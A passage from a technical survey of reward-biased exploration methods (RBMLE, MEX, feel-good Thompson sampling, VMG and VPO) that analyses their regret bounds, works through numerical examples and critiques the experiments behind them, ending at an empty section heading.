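For the workshop machine with a new crew that succeeds 90% of the time, there are two states and two actions, $p_{\min}$ is 0.1, and the gap between averages of 0.9 and 0.8 is also 0.1, so a has to exceed 800. Even with the best choice of a, the leading term can be as large as 200 million times log T. A manager who always called the wrong crew would lose 0.1 per day, and the total loss would stay below that figure for about 50 billion days. The theorem also omits a factor of about $2bT_p$ that appears in the last step of the proof, so the printed bound is too small. $T_p$ is the longest expected time to get from one state to another under any policy. For the machine, the omitted factor is at least 40.

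The learner also has to know the gap to choose $a$, although Mete and colleagues list only $p_{\min}$ and which transitions are impossible as prior knowledge. They give no version that estimates the gap during learning, although one exists for bandits.

Mete and colleagues compared RBMLE with UCRL2 and TSDE in simulations on three MDPs. UCRL2 builds a confidence set for the transition probabilities and acts on the most optimistic model in it, while TSDE is a form of Thompson sampling. All three algorithms used the same pre-generated transitions, which removes one source of random variation. RBMLE had the lowest cumulative regret on all three MDPs, and Mete and colleagues describe its advantage on a random MDP with 20 states and 20 actions as significant.

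However, as in the bandit experiments, the good results come from a much weaker bias than the theorem requires. The weight in these runs was 10 log t, but for 20 states and 20 actions, the theorem would require more than 160,000 log t, even if $p_{\min}$ and the gap were both 1. The simulated algorithm also ended an episode whenever the visits to some state-action pair had doubled, and it searched for the estimate with extended value iteration, which may miss the global maximum.

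### Maximize to Explore

A table of transition probabilities is impractical for most problems. With 20 states and 20 actions it already has 8,000 entries, and the state of a robot is continuous. In MEX, Liu and colleagues allow any class of models, including neural networks. The learner plays K episodes of H steps from the same starting state, and J is now the expected total reward in an episode. Before episode k, the learner picks

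$$\theta_k\in\arg\max_\theta\big\{J^*(\theta)-\eta\,L_{k-1}(\theta)\big\},$$

where $L_{k-1}$ is the loss on all the data so far. Its candidate for the best policy is $\pi_k$, the optimal policy for $\theta_k$.

In the model-based version, θ describes the transition probabilities and L is the negative log-likelihood. In the model-free version, θ is a function Q(x, u) that estimates how much reward the learner can still earn after taking action u in state x, and J*(θ) is the highest Q-value in the starting state. Instead of a likelihood, the loss uses the squared Bellman error, which compares each Q-value with the reward received plus the highest Q-value in the next state. Because the next state is random, even the true Q-function has errors on individual transitions, so MEX subtracts the smallest error that any function in the class achieves on the same targets.

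### Splitting the regret

The proof for MEX adds and subtracts the value that the estimate promises:

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^K\big[J^*(\theta^\circ)-J^*(\theta_k)\big]+\sum_{k=1}^K\big[J^*(\theta_k)-J(\theta^\circ,\pi_k)\big].$$

The first sum measures missing optimism, which is how far the predicted value falls below the true optimal value. The second sum measures prediction error, which is the difference between the model's predicted value for $\pi_k$ and the true value of $\pi_k$.

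The example with two slot machines illustrates both parts. Arm 1 pays 0.6 on average under both models, while arm 2 pays 0.3 under model A and 0.8 under model B. If B is true and the learner believes A, the missing optimism is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 per round and the prediction error is zero, because A is right about arm 1. If A is true and the learner believes B, the missing optimism is −0.2 and the prediction error is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, for a total of 0.3.

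The value term in the objective controls the missing optimism. Write α = 1/η. Since $\theta_k$ has the highest score of all models, its score is at least that of the truth, and rearranging gives

$$J^*(\theta^\circ)-J^*(\theta_k)\le\frac{1}{\alpha}\big[L_{k-1}(\theta^\circ)-L_{k-1}(\theta_k)\big].$$

The proof for linear-quadratic control contains the same step. The true model can fit the data worse than $\theta_k$, but only by luck, and luck is limited. Let $E_k$ be the total squared error that $\theta_k$ makes on the policies that collected the earlier data. For transition probabilities, the proof measures this error by the squared Hellinger distance between the predicted and true distributions. Up to constant factors, with high probability,

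$$L_{k-1}(\theta^\circ)-L_{k-1}(\theta_k)\le C-E_k,\qquad C=H\log(H/\delta)+\log(\text{number of models}).$$

The constant C allows for models that fit the data well by chance, and it grows with the number of models because a larger class is more likely to contain one. For infinite classes, a count of sufficiently different models replaces the number of models. A model with a large past error $E_k$ fits the data badly, so the learner would choose it only if its predicted value were very high, which would make its missing optimism negative.

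Such a model can have a large prediction error, and bounding that error requires an assumption about the environment. Liu and colleagues use the generalized eluder coefficient from *GEC* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022). It measures how often a learner's models can fit the old data but mispredict the results of new policies. Suppose a learner faces many unrelated slot machines. A model can be right about all the machines tried so far and wrong about the next one, so the coefficient grows with the number of machines. If the rewards all depend on a few shared features, a model that fits the past data soon has to predict new choices well too, so the coefficient is small.

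Formally, the coefficient is the smallest number d for which every sequence of models satisfies

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\big[J^*(\theta_k)-J(\theta^\circ,\pi_k)\big]\le\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{k=1}^KE_k+\frac{d}{2\mu}+\text{terms of order }\sqrt K$$

for all μ > 0. The inequality does not limit how badly any single model may fit. This suits a value-biased estimate, which has no fixed confidence set to stay in.

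The last step is to choose μ = 2/α. The past errors then enter the prediction error as $+\sum E_k/\alpha$ and the missing optimism as $-\sum E_k/\alpha$, so they cancel. What remains, apart from terms of order √K, is

$$\text{Regret}(K)\lesssim\frac{KC}{\alpha}+\frac{\alpha d}{4}.$$

The first term is large when the bias is weak, because the learner may keep underestimating the environment's value, and the second is large when the bias is strong, because the learner spends more time on models that overestimate it. With K = 10,000, C = 20 and d = 5, a weight of 40 gives a bound of 5,000 + 50, and a weight of 4,000 gives 50 + 5,000. The best weight is 400, where both terms are 500. In general, the two terms are equal at $\alpha=2\sqrt{KC/d}$, where the bound is $\sqrt{dCK}$. This weight is of order √K because the first term is proportional to K/α and the second to α.

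Mete and colleagues can use a weight of order log T because their theorem, like the one for Gaussian bandits, relies on the gap. The MEX bound does not use a gap, so it includes the shortfall in optimism from every episode.

For some classes of environments, the learner has to collect data with a separate exploration policy instead of $\pi_k$. The regret bound still adds up the losses of $\pi_k$, so in those cases it covers the policies the learner would recommend, not the reward the learner loses while exploring. Kumar and Becker's controller, by contrast, always acts on its current estimate.

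### Simulated robots with sparse rewards

Liu and colleagues tested MEX on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which virtual robots learn to move. In the sparse-reward tasks, a robot receives a reward only when it reaches a target speed or position, so a learner that never reaches the target by chance gets no reward to learn from. For the model-free version, the target was a speed of 3 for three robots and the point (2, 0) for a four-legged "ant". For the model-based version, the target was a speed of 1 for the walker and 1.5 for the hopper, cheetah and ant.

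The model-free version of MEX did much better than TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, which failed on many of the sparse-reward tasks. The model-based version beat its baseline, MBPO, on the sparse-reward tasks and learned faster on difficult tasks with ordinary rewards. Liu and colleagues average over only five random seeds and present the returns as learning curves without a table, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

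The comparison with MBPO is still more informative than the model-free one, because MEX differs from MBPO only in adding the gradient of the value to the model update. This gradient makes transitions that turn out better than expected more probable in the model. MBPO is therefore MEX with α = 0, a comparison that was missing for linear-quadratic control. The model-free comparison involves more than one change, because a plain value term made the policy unstable and Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the value of a random policy and add an entropy term.

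The weight used in the experiments also differs from the theory. It was 0.001 in the sparse tasks, except for the model-based hopper, where it was 0.0001. Liu and colleagues equate this number with 1/η, but the experiments average the loss over the stored data while the theorem sums it. A fixed weight of 0.001 on the average is equivalent to a weight on the sum of 100 after 100,000 transitions and 1,000 after a million. This summed weight grows in proportion to the data, so in a long enough run it would violate Kumar and Becker's condition that α(t)/t go to zero. Up to a million transitions, it is no larger than the square root of the number of transitions.

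### How MEX differs from the 1982 method

Liu and colleagues argue that MEX is a different algorithm from Kumar and Becker's, because the older one estimates the model and optimizes the policy separately. The two update rules are

$$\text{1982:}\quad\theta_t\in\arg\max_\theta\big\{\alpha(t)\log f(J^*(\theta))-L(\theta)\big\},\quad\text{then act by }\pi_{\theta_t};$$

$$\text{MEX:}\quad\theta_k\in\arg\max_\theta\big\{J^*(\theta)-\eta L(\theta)\big\},\quad\text{then act by }\pi_{\theta_k}.$$

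If f is the exponential function and α = 1/η, both rules choose the same model from the same data and then the same policy. Both are also joint maximizations over models and policies, because J*(θ) is the maximum of J(θ, π) over π. Liu and colleagues point this out for MEX, and Mete and colleagues had already written the 1982 rule with both maximizations in 2020, so the two rules differ here only in notation.

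"Maximize to Explore" states that the MEX objective is not a Lagrangian. This distinguishes MEX from confidence-set methods, but not from the 1982 method, whose weight α(t) is also fixed in advance.

The real differences lie elsewhere:

| | 1982 method | Episodic RBMLE (2020) | MEX, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | long-run average reward | long-run average reward | total reward in H steps |
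| New estimate | every step | at the start of doubling episodes | every H steps |
| Weight | any α(t) with α(t) → ∞ and α(t)/t → 0 | of order log t | constant, of order √K |
| Models | finite list | all tables with the known impossible transitions | any class with a small eluder coefficient |
| Guarantee | optimal average reward | regret of order log T | regret of order √K |

The first three rows concern the algorithm. Because the weight is constant, the designer has to know K in advance, and a learner that kept the same weight far beyond K episodes could get stuck, as with any constant weight. The last two rows concern proven results, where MEX goes well beyond its predecessors. It has a finite-time bound for a very broad range of environments, and its model-free version has no counterpart in the earlier work.

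Liu and colleagues overstate their result, however, when they call the earlier settings special cases covered by their guarantee. Their theorem assumes restarts and rewards between 0 and 1, but Mete and colleagues study a single uninterrupted run, and the costs in linear-quadratic control are unbounded. A bound of order √K also does not imply one of order log T.

### Feel-good Thompson sampling

The objective of MEX goes back to Kumar and Becker, but its proof builds on Zhang's (2021) *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, which splits the regret into the same two parts for an algorithm that draws its model at random.

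Ordinary Thompson sampling draws a model from the posterior distribution, which weights each model by its prior probability times its likelihood, and then acts as if that model were true. Zhang shows how this can fail, using an example with two arms and a million equally likely models. Arm 1 gives a reward of 0.5 under every model. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 under the true model, but at most 0.4 under every other model. The learner tries arm 2 only when it happens to draw the true model, and until then it gets no information, because arm 1's reward is the same under every model. Over 10,000 rounds it has a 99% chance of never drawing the true model, so its expected regret is at least 4,950.

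If the true model were drawn from the uniform prior, this case would have a one-in-a-million chance of occurring and would hardly affect the average, for which ordinary Thompson sampling has good guarantees. The example matters for guarantees that must hold for every possible true model.

Zhang's remedy is to add a value term to the log-likelihood in each round. The posterior becomes

$$p(\theta\,|\,\text{data})\propto p_0(\theta)\exp\Big(-\sum_s\eta\,\big(f(\theta,x_s,a_s)-r_s\big)^2+\lambda\sum_s\min\{b,\,f(\theta,x_s)\}\Big),$$

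where f(θ, x, a) is the reward that model θ predicts for action a in context x, and f(θ, x) is the highest such prediction for any action. The constant b caps the bonus. With λ = 1/√T = 0.01 and b = 1, every round in the example multiplies the odds of the true model against any other by $e^{0.005}$. The true model reaches even odds against all the others together after about 2,800 rounds, at a cost of at most 1,400 or so. For N models and U actions, Zhang proves a regret bound of $4\sqrt{(U+2)T\log N}$, which is about 3,000 here and has the best possible order.

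When the context does not change, the bonus after t rounds is λt times the model's optimal value (up to the cap), so the most probable model is a reward-biased estimate with α(t) = λt. With λ = 1/√T, this weight reaches √T after T rounds, the same order as in MEX. Zhang bounds the prediction error with a "decoupling coefficient", which is at most the number of actions. According to Liu and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues built on Zhang's idea to extend posterior sampling to general MDPs, and MEX uses the eluder coefficient from that work. MEX replaces the random draw with a maximization, which is usually easier to do with neural networks.

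Zhang also extends the method to reinforcement learning, with a bonus for the predicted value at the start of each episode, but covers only environments with deterministic transitions.

### Games with several players

With more than one player, it is no longer obvious which value a learner should be optimistic about. In a zero-sum game, a higher value for one player means a lower value for the other. Liu and colleagues extend MEX to two-player zero-sum games by fitting two models, one that favors a high equilibrium value for the first player and another that favors a low value against the policy that the first player has just chosen. Their regret bound covers only the first player.

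Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize without Bonus*, found a more symmetric solution, which they trace back to Kumar and Becker. Their algorithm, VMG, first computes an equilibrium $\pi_t$ of the current model, a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating. It then fits a new model by minimizing

$$L(\theta)-\alpha\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{\pi^n}J_n(\theta,\pi^n,\pi_t^{-n}),$$

where $J_n$ is the value for player n and $\pi_t^{-n}$ stands for the policies of the other N − 1 players. The value term favors models in which players could do well by changing their policies while the others keep theirs. VMG then collects one set of data under $\pi_t$ and one for each player's best deviation, so every suspected opportunity gets a test.

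With α of order √T, the regret is of order $d\sqrt{H^3T}$ up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in a linear model of the transitions. This bound has the same order as the MEX bound but covers all the players. It also holds for games with more than two players and no zero-sum structure. Computing a Nash equilibrium is generally intractable in these games, so VMG aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate through a shared random signal and none gains by ignoring it. As with MEX, the regret is computed from the policies $\pi_t$ and excludes what the players lose while testing deviations. Yang and colleagues report no experiments.

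With a single player, the criterion above reduces to that of MEX. But if one starts from the zero-sum version and gives the opponent only one action, the value term becomes

$$J^*(\theta)-J(\theta,\pi_t),$$

which is the regret of the current policy under the model. To see the difference, suppose a learner is playing arm 1, which pays 0.6 under models A and B. Add a model D under which arm 1 pays 0.8 and arm 2 pays 0.3. The original value term favors B and D equally, since both have an optimal value of 0.8. The new one gives B a bonus of 0.2 and D none, because D is optimistic only about the arm that the learner is already playing. Liu and colleagues subtracted the value of a random policy in their MuJoCo experiments for the sake of stability, whereas here the baseline is the learner's own policy and follows from the theory.

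VMG also allows a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, as in RLHF. The penalty gives the best responses a closed form, but the regret bound remains of order √T. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) shows that a faster rate is possible for bandits when regret is measured in KL-regularized value. A policy's loss is then proportional to its KL divergence from the optimal policy, which depends on the squared errors in the estimated rewards. These typically shrink like 1/t, so their sum grows only like log T. The paper proves regret of this order for an optimistic algorithm and a form of Thompson sampling, neither of which uses a value term. The faster rate depends on keeping the weight on the KL penalty fixed. As that weight approaches zero, the guarantee returns to roughly √T.

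## Value-incentivized preference optimization: one objective with two signs

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) applies the value term to human preferences. Mei and colleagues posted the method in May 2024 and revised the paper in February 2025. Its first author is Shicong Cen, so later work cites it as Cen et al. The team names Kumar and Becker's 1982 paper as an inspiration, together with the later work on bandits and Markov decision processes, and says that VPO is the first to take reward biasing to offline data and to RLHF. The objective is the general form with a reward function r in place of the model θ:

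$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\big\{L(r)-s\,\alpha\,J^*(r)\big\}.$$

The sign s is +1 when developers can collect new comparisons during training and −1 when the dataset is fixed.

The claim to be first needs some qualification. Conservative Q-learning penalized high value estimates on fixed data in 2020, and Mei and colleagues present VPO as theoretical support for it. They also list three papers from about the same time with similar objectives for RLHF. VPO differs from these mainly in using one likelihood criterion for both signs.

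### Rewards without a zero point

In the earlier example with two responses, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1, the optimal value J* was 0.62. Changing the rewards to 6 and 5 leaves the comparison probabilities and the optimal policy unchanged but raises J* to 5.62. An optimistic learner could therefore improve its objective without limit by raising all rewards by the same amount, and a pessimistic learner could do so by lowering them, so neither objective has a minimum. The problem did not arise for Kumar and Becker, whose controller was given the reward of every state and had to learn only the transitions.

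The shift can also differ for every prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that in ordinary reward modeling, one can fix the shift with any convenient normalization, or ignore it and use only the rankings. With a value term, the normalization affects the result.

VPO chooses a calibration policy π_cal and admits only reward functions whose average under that policy is zero:

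$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]=0.$$

A single equation for all prompts together is enough, because J* changes only by the average shift. Chen and colleagues reach the same result without restricting r. They subtract the calibration policy's expected reward from the value:

$$J(r,\pi;\pi_{\text{cal}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

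Either way, J* now measures how much better than the calibration policy a language model could do, after paying the KL penalty.

The choice of π_cal can reverse the direction of the bias. Let d be the reward of the first response minus that of the second. If the calibration policy always gives the second response, J* is log((1 + e^d)/2), which grows with d. If it always gives the first, J* is log((1 + e^(−d))/2), which shrinks as d grows. Optimism in VPO therefore favors responses that the calibration policy tends not to give, so from the same data, an optimistic learner leans toward the first response in one case and the second in the other.

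### From the value term to a policy loss

For Markov chains and linear systems, the value term was the expensive part of the method, because each evaluation of J* meant solving a control problem. In RLHF the exact solution of the KL-regularized problem gives J* in three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
J^*(r;\pi_{\text{cal}})&=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log Z_r(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}[r(x,y)]\\
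&=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y)\big]\\
&=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi_r(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the optimal value β E log Z_r minus the calibration policy's reward. The second moves log Z_r inside the average over responses, which doesn't change the value because Z_r depends only on the prompt. The third uses the formula for the optimal policy to replace r − β log Z_r with β log(π_r/π_ref). This removes both r and Z_r, and with Z_r the sum over every possible response. In the two-response example with a uniform calibration policy, the optimal probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269 give a J* of 0.12, which is the optimal value of 0.62 minus the average reward of 0.5.

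The likelihood term becomes the DPO loss, as before. Any policy that gives every response a positive probability is optimal for some reward function, so the learner can search over policies directly. The term with log π_ref does not depend on π and can go. What remains is

$$L_{\text{VPO}}(\pi)=L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+s\,\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big].$$

Minimizing this loss lowers the probability of the calibration responses when s = +1 and raises it when s = −1. Up to a constant, the last expectation is −E KL(π_cal‖π), so the optimistic version moves the policy away from π_cal and the pessimistic version moves it closer. This divergence averages over responses from π_cal, whereas the KL penalty in J averages over the policy's own responses.

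The method needs little extra computation, only drawing responses from π_cal and evaluating their log-probabilities. For offline data, Mei and colleagues suggest using either the reference policy or the preferred responses in the dataset as π_cal. The second choice adds ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers. This resembles DPO-Positive, a 2024 method by Pal and colleagues, who had found that DPO can reduce the probability of a preferred answer, since it only has to reduce the probability of the rejected answer more. Mei and colleagues also show that treating each token, instead of the whole response, as an action gives the same loss.

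The pessimistic objective, L + αJ*, is easier to minimize than the optimistic one, L − αJ*. Both L and J* are convex functions of the rewards, so the pessimistic objective is convex too. The optimistic objective is a difference of convex functions, which may have several local minima or none.

### Three responses, one of them never compared

A small example shows how the loss treats a response missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. People have compared a with b four times and preferred a three times. Nobody has compared c with either.

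Let u = p_a/(p_a + p_b) be the share of a in the probability that does not go to c. The DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-3\log u-\log(1-u),$$

which is smallest at u = 0.75. The probability of c does not appear in it. The policies (0.75, 0.25, 0), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.003, 0.001, 0.996) all fit the data equally well, so the outcome depends on how the training runs. Gradient descent on a separate score for each response, starting from the reference policy, never changes the score of c and ends at (0.523, 0.174, 0.302). In a language model the responses share parameters, so training on a and b can move c in either direction.

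Now add the value term with α = 2 and the pessimistic sign, and let the calibration policy be uniform. The loss becomes

$$-\tfrac{11}{3}\log u-\tfrac{5}{3}\log(1-u)-\tfrac43\log(1-p_c)-\tfrac23\log p_c .$$

The minimum is at u = 11/16 and p_c = 1/3, which gives the policy (0.458, 0.208, 0.333). The penalty weakens the preference for a over b, as would adding two-thirds of an observation in favor of each response. The probability of c equals its calibration probability for any positive α because no comparison affects it.

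If the calibration policy instead gives a and b probability ½ each, the loss is

$$-4\log u-2\log(1-u)-2\log(1-p_c),$$

and the minimum is (0.667, 0.333, 0). Both objectives are pessimistic, but one leaves the untested response at its reference probability and the other rules it out. With uniform calibration, lowering the reward of c also lowers the average against which a and b are measured, which raises J*. Under the second calibration policy the reward of c has no effect on that average, so the learner can lower it indefinitely at no cost. A developer who worries about untested answers would want the second, and should know that the sign alone does not provide it.

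With s = +1 and the second calibration policy, the loss is

$$-2\log u+2\log(1-p_c),$$

which falls without limit as p_c approaches 1. All the probability goes to c, since no comparison contradicts an arbitrarily high reward for it. Only a bound on the rewards prevents this. If calibrated rewards must lie between −2 and 2, the optimistic policy gives c a probability of 0.75. With bounds of −5 and 5, the figure is 0.98. (The bound of 2 also softens the pessimistic result, leaving c with 0.06 instead of zero.) Uniform calibration does not help the optimistic learner. Its loss then falls without limit both as p_c approaches 1 and as it approaches 0, because giving c a terrible reward makes a and b look excellent by comparison.

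Giving the untested response a high probability is reasonable if people then compare it with something else. But online VPO draws both responses in a pair from the current policy. With the bound of 2, about 37% of the pairs would compare c with a or b. With the bound of 5, only 3% would, and nearly all the rest would compare c with itself.

### Regret of order √T with an exponential factor

In each round of the online version, the current policy answers a new prompt twice, a person or another model picks the better response, and the learner refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. For the theorem, Mei and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in d known features and that both the true and the fitted rewards stay between −C and C. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

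$$\text{Regret}(T)\lesssim e^{\,2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa dT},\qquad \alpha\approx e^{-(2C+C/\beta)}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\kappa d\log T}},$$

where κ is the largest ratio of π_cal(y|x) to π_ref(y|x). Drawing M comparisons per round divides the regret bound by √M and multiplies the weight by the same factor.

The proof follows the one for MEX, with the same split into missing optimism and prediction error and the same origin for the √T weight. The exponential factor comes from two features of RLHF. The first, which accounts for e^(2C), is that a win rate close to 100% contains little information about the size of the reward difference. A difference of 6 gives the better response a 99.75% chance of winning and a difference of 8 gives it 99.97%, so telling them apart takes very many comparisons.

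The factor e^(C/β) arises because the value is measured for the current policy relative to π_cal, while the data are comparisons among the current policy's own responses. The proof can relate the two only if the current policy produces π_cal's responses reasonably often. But a policy that is optimal for rewards between −C and C can make a response e^(2C/β) times rarer than the reference policy does, and the bound contains the square root of that ratio, e^(C/β).

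With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000. Even for κ = d = 1 and without the logarithms, the bound on average regret per round falls below 1 only after 26 billion comparisons. The prescribed weight after a million comparisons would be about 0.006, which is almost no bias. A smaller β makes this far worse. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, worked best with β around 0.01 or 0.02, which would put the exponent at 52 or more.

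Mei and colleagues also assume that the fitted rewards stay below C in every round, but the policy loss does not enforce this, and in the three-response example the rewards grow without bound.

### A gap of order 1/√N from fixed data

For the pessimistic version the weight is α = √N, where N is the number of comparisons in the dataset. With high probability, the suboptimality gap is at most of order

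$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt N}\,\Big\|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\phi\Big\|_{(\Sigma+I/N)^{-1}}+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt N}.$$

Here φ is the feature vector of a response, π* is the optimal policy under the true reward, and Σ is built from the feature differences in the compared pairs. The norm is large when the comparisons provide little information about the optimal policy. The constants C₁ and C₂ grow exponentially with the reward bound C, but there is no factor e^(C/β), because the learner no longer chooses the comparisons. Both constants also contain a similar norm for the difference between the learned policy and π_cal.

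The proof divides the gap into two parts, the underestimate of the optimal policy and the overestimate of the learned one. Mei and colleagues show that $\hat r$ and its optimal policy $\hat\pi$ form a saddle point, which is the basis of the worst-case reading of the negative sign. In particular, $\hat r$ minimizes L(r) + αJ(r, $\hat\pi$), so with r° as the true reward,

$$J(\hat r,\hat\pi)-J(r^\circ,\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{\alpha}\big[L(r^\circ)-L(\hat r)\big].$$

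The true reward can fit the data worse than $\hat r$ only by chance, so the right-hand side is small when α is of order √N. The penalty therefore controls the overestimate, but the underestimate of the optimal policy's value still depends on coverage.

The printed theorem needs three corrections, none of which changes the dependence on N. The proof reverses the two losses in the last formula and then adds coverage terms to bound the result. With the losses in the right order, the overestimate shrinks like 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, without any condition on coverage. The factor e^C should be e^(2C), as in the online proof, because two rewards between −C and C can differ by 2C.

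The norm in the bound also needs correcting. If each response has its own feature, as in the three-response example, comparisons give no information about raising all three rewards by the same amount. Every policy's average feature vector has a component in that direction, so the norm grows like √N and the bound stops shrinking. But every admissible reward averages zero under π_cal, so the proof can subtract the calibration policy's average features from those of the optimal policy π*. The corrected norm measures whether the comparisons cover the difference between the two policies. If π* and π_cal give c different probabilities, more comparisons of a and b will not cover that difference.

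### Comparing the wrong pairs

Li and Yan show that the exponential dependence on the reward scale in the online case comes from the algorithm and not just the proof. Their example also has three responses and a uniform reference policy. One response has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0, and the calibration policy puts more than half of its probability on the response with reward 1. Rewards may range from 0 to r_max, with r_max/β at least 3. For every positive α, there is at least a 16% chance that online VPO falls short of the optimum by at least 0.5 in every round from the second to about round ½e^(r_max/β). With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this lasts about 11,000 rounds.

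The trouble starts if both responses in the first pair are poor, which happens with probability 4/9. The value term then favors giving the untested good response the lowest possible reward, because a poor calibration policy leaves the most room for improvement. The good response's probability falls to e^(−r_max/β) or less, and the learner keeps comparing the two poor responses, which provides no information about the good one.

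Kumar and Becker's argument that overestimates correct themselves holds only if the data collected under a policy determine that policy's value. In VPO the value is an advantage over π_cal, and comparisons between two of the current policy's own responses do not determine it. An overestimate of this advantage can therefore persist, so the bonus can cause the kind of lock-in it was meant to prevent.

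Li and Yan propose using the current policy as the calibration policy and comparing a response from the previous policy with one from the current policy. For a finite set of responses and no prompts, they prove regret of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with only polynomial dependence on the other quantities. The exponent is 0.52 for β = 0.1 and 0.67 for β = 1, so for larger β it clearly grows faster than √T. Their counterexample to VPO requires a calibration policy that mostly gives the best response. Calibrating on rejected responses, as Mei and colleagues do in their online language-model experiments, would normally avoid this problem.

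### Experiments with bandits and small language models

Mei and colleagues first tested VPO on two synthetic problems, averaging over 50 runs. One has ten responses with random rewards between 0 and 1, and the other has 50 responses whose rewards depend on the prompt through ten features. Online, VPO with a well-chosen α had slightly higher regret than maximum likelihood in the first 100 iterations but lower regret in the long run. Offline, the pessimistic version had a consistently smaller suboptimality gap than maximum likelihood.

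In the first problem, β = 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy changes the relative odds of any two responses by at most a factor of e, about 2.7. A learner whose reward estimates stay near that range therefore keeps sampling every response fairly often, which makes the lock-in that Li and Yan describe unlikely. For the online version of the second problem, Mei and colleagues set β to 5, which also keeps the policy closer to the reference policy than β = 1 would.

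The offline test with language models used ARC-Challenge, a set of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions, 1,172 of them for testing. Mei and colleagues turned each training question into three comparisons, pairing the correct answer with each wrong one. They trained Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and the smaller Flan-T5-XL for 3,000 steps. VPO was more accurate than both DPO and IPO, a related method that does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after 1,000 steps, while VPO's stayed steady.

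The calibration policy here was the correct answer, so with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the value term adds supervised training on the correct answers with a weight of 0.1. This training could well explain the result without any reference to uncertainty. Because the correct answer is preferred in every comparison, widening the margin always lowers the DPO loss, even if the correct answer becomes less likely and the model drifts toward other text. Supervised training stops that drift. The dataset also covers all the answer choices, so the experiment hardly tests how the method treats answers missing from the data. Mei and colleagues do not report a comparison with plain supervised training, which would have shown how much the preference loss contributes.

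For the online version, they trained PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset. A larger model, PaLM 2-XS, chose the better of two summaries. The baseline was online DPO, which collects comparisons in the same way but has no value term. VPO's win rate against the initial model fluctuated more during training than the baseline's, especially with the larger of the two weights on the value term, but ended up higher. In direct comparisons after 5,000 steps, VPO beat online DPO, and the larger weight did better.

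Mei and colleagues reduced the weight during training as α/√(1 + steps), with α set to 0.1 or 0.01. If the loss is averaged over each batch, as is usual, this is equivalent to a weight of order √t on the summed loss, which satisfies both of Kumar and Becker's conditions. But the weight is small, and even when it starts at 0.1 it falls to 0.0014 after 5,000 steps. The calibration policy consisted of the responses that lost their comparisons, so in practice the bonus lowers the probability of rejected summaries. Those responses change with the policy, whereas the theorem requires a fixed π_cal that is independent of the algorithm. The PaLM 2-XS model that supplied the training labels also judged the evaluation, so the win rates measure how well the summaries match that model's preferences.

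The last experiment used Zephyr-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and about 61,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. After one stage of ordinary DPO on a quarter of the data, Mei and colleagues ran three rounds of VPO on the other quarters, using PairRM, a small ranking model, to label the preferences. They took the results for iterative DPO from another paper with a similar setup. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers a system's answers to those of a fixed reference model, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10.

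| | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first DPO stage | 15.41 | 14.44 | 7.31 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 20.53 | 16.69 | 7.53 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 22.12 | 19.82 | 7.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 22.19 | 19.88 | 7.46 |
| VPO, round 1 | 22.53 | 19.09 | 7.50 |
| VPO, round 2 | 21.84 | 18.78 | 7.62 |
| VPO, round 3 | 22.15 | 19.58 | 7.61 |

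VPO's best length-controlled win rate is 22.53, against 22.19 for DPO. That 0.34 difference is half the drop in VPO's own score between its first and second rounds, and DPO has the higher best raw win rate. Mei and colleagues also tried two ways of ranking new responses for VPO and reported the better checkpoint, which gave VPO an extra chance at a high score. The strongest evidence for VPO is from the first round, where it leads DPO by two points and already matches DPO's score after three rounds. If exploration caused this lead, one would expect it to grow as the policy collects more of its own data, but VPO's length-controlled score did not improve after the first round.

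All of this evidence is from 2024 and comes from models that were small even then. In the same comparison, GPT-4 Turbo had a length-controlled win rate of 55%. There is some evidence that the pessimistic sign counters DPO's decline during long training, though the ARC experiment cannot separate the effect of pessimism from that of supervised learning. The evidence that the optimistic sign improves exploration is weak.

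### How later surveys describe the method

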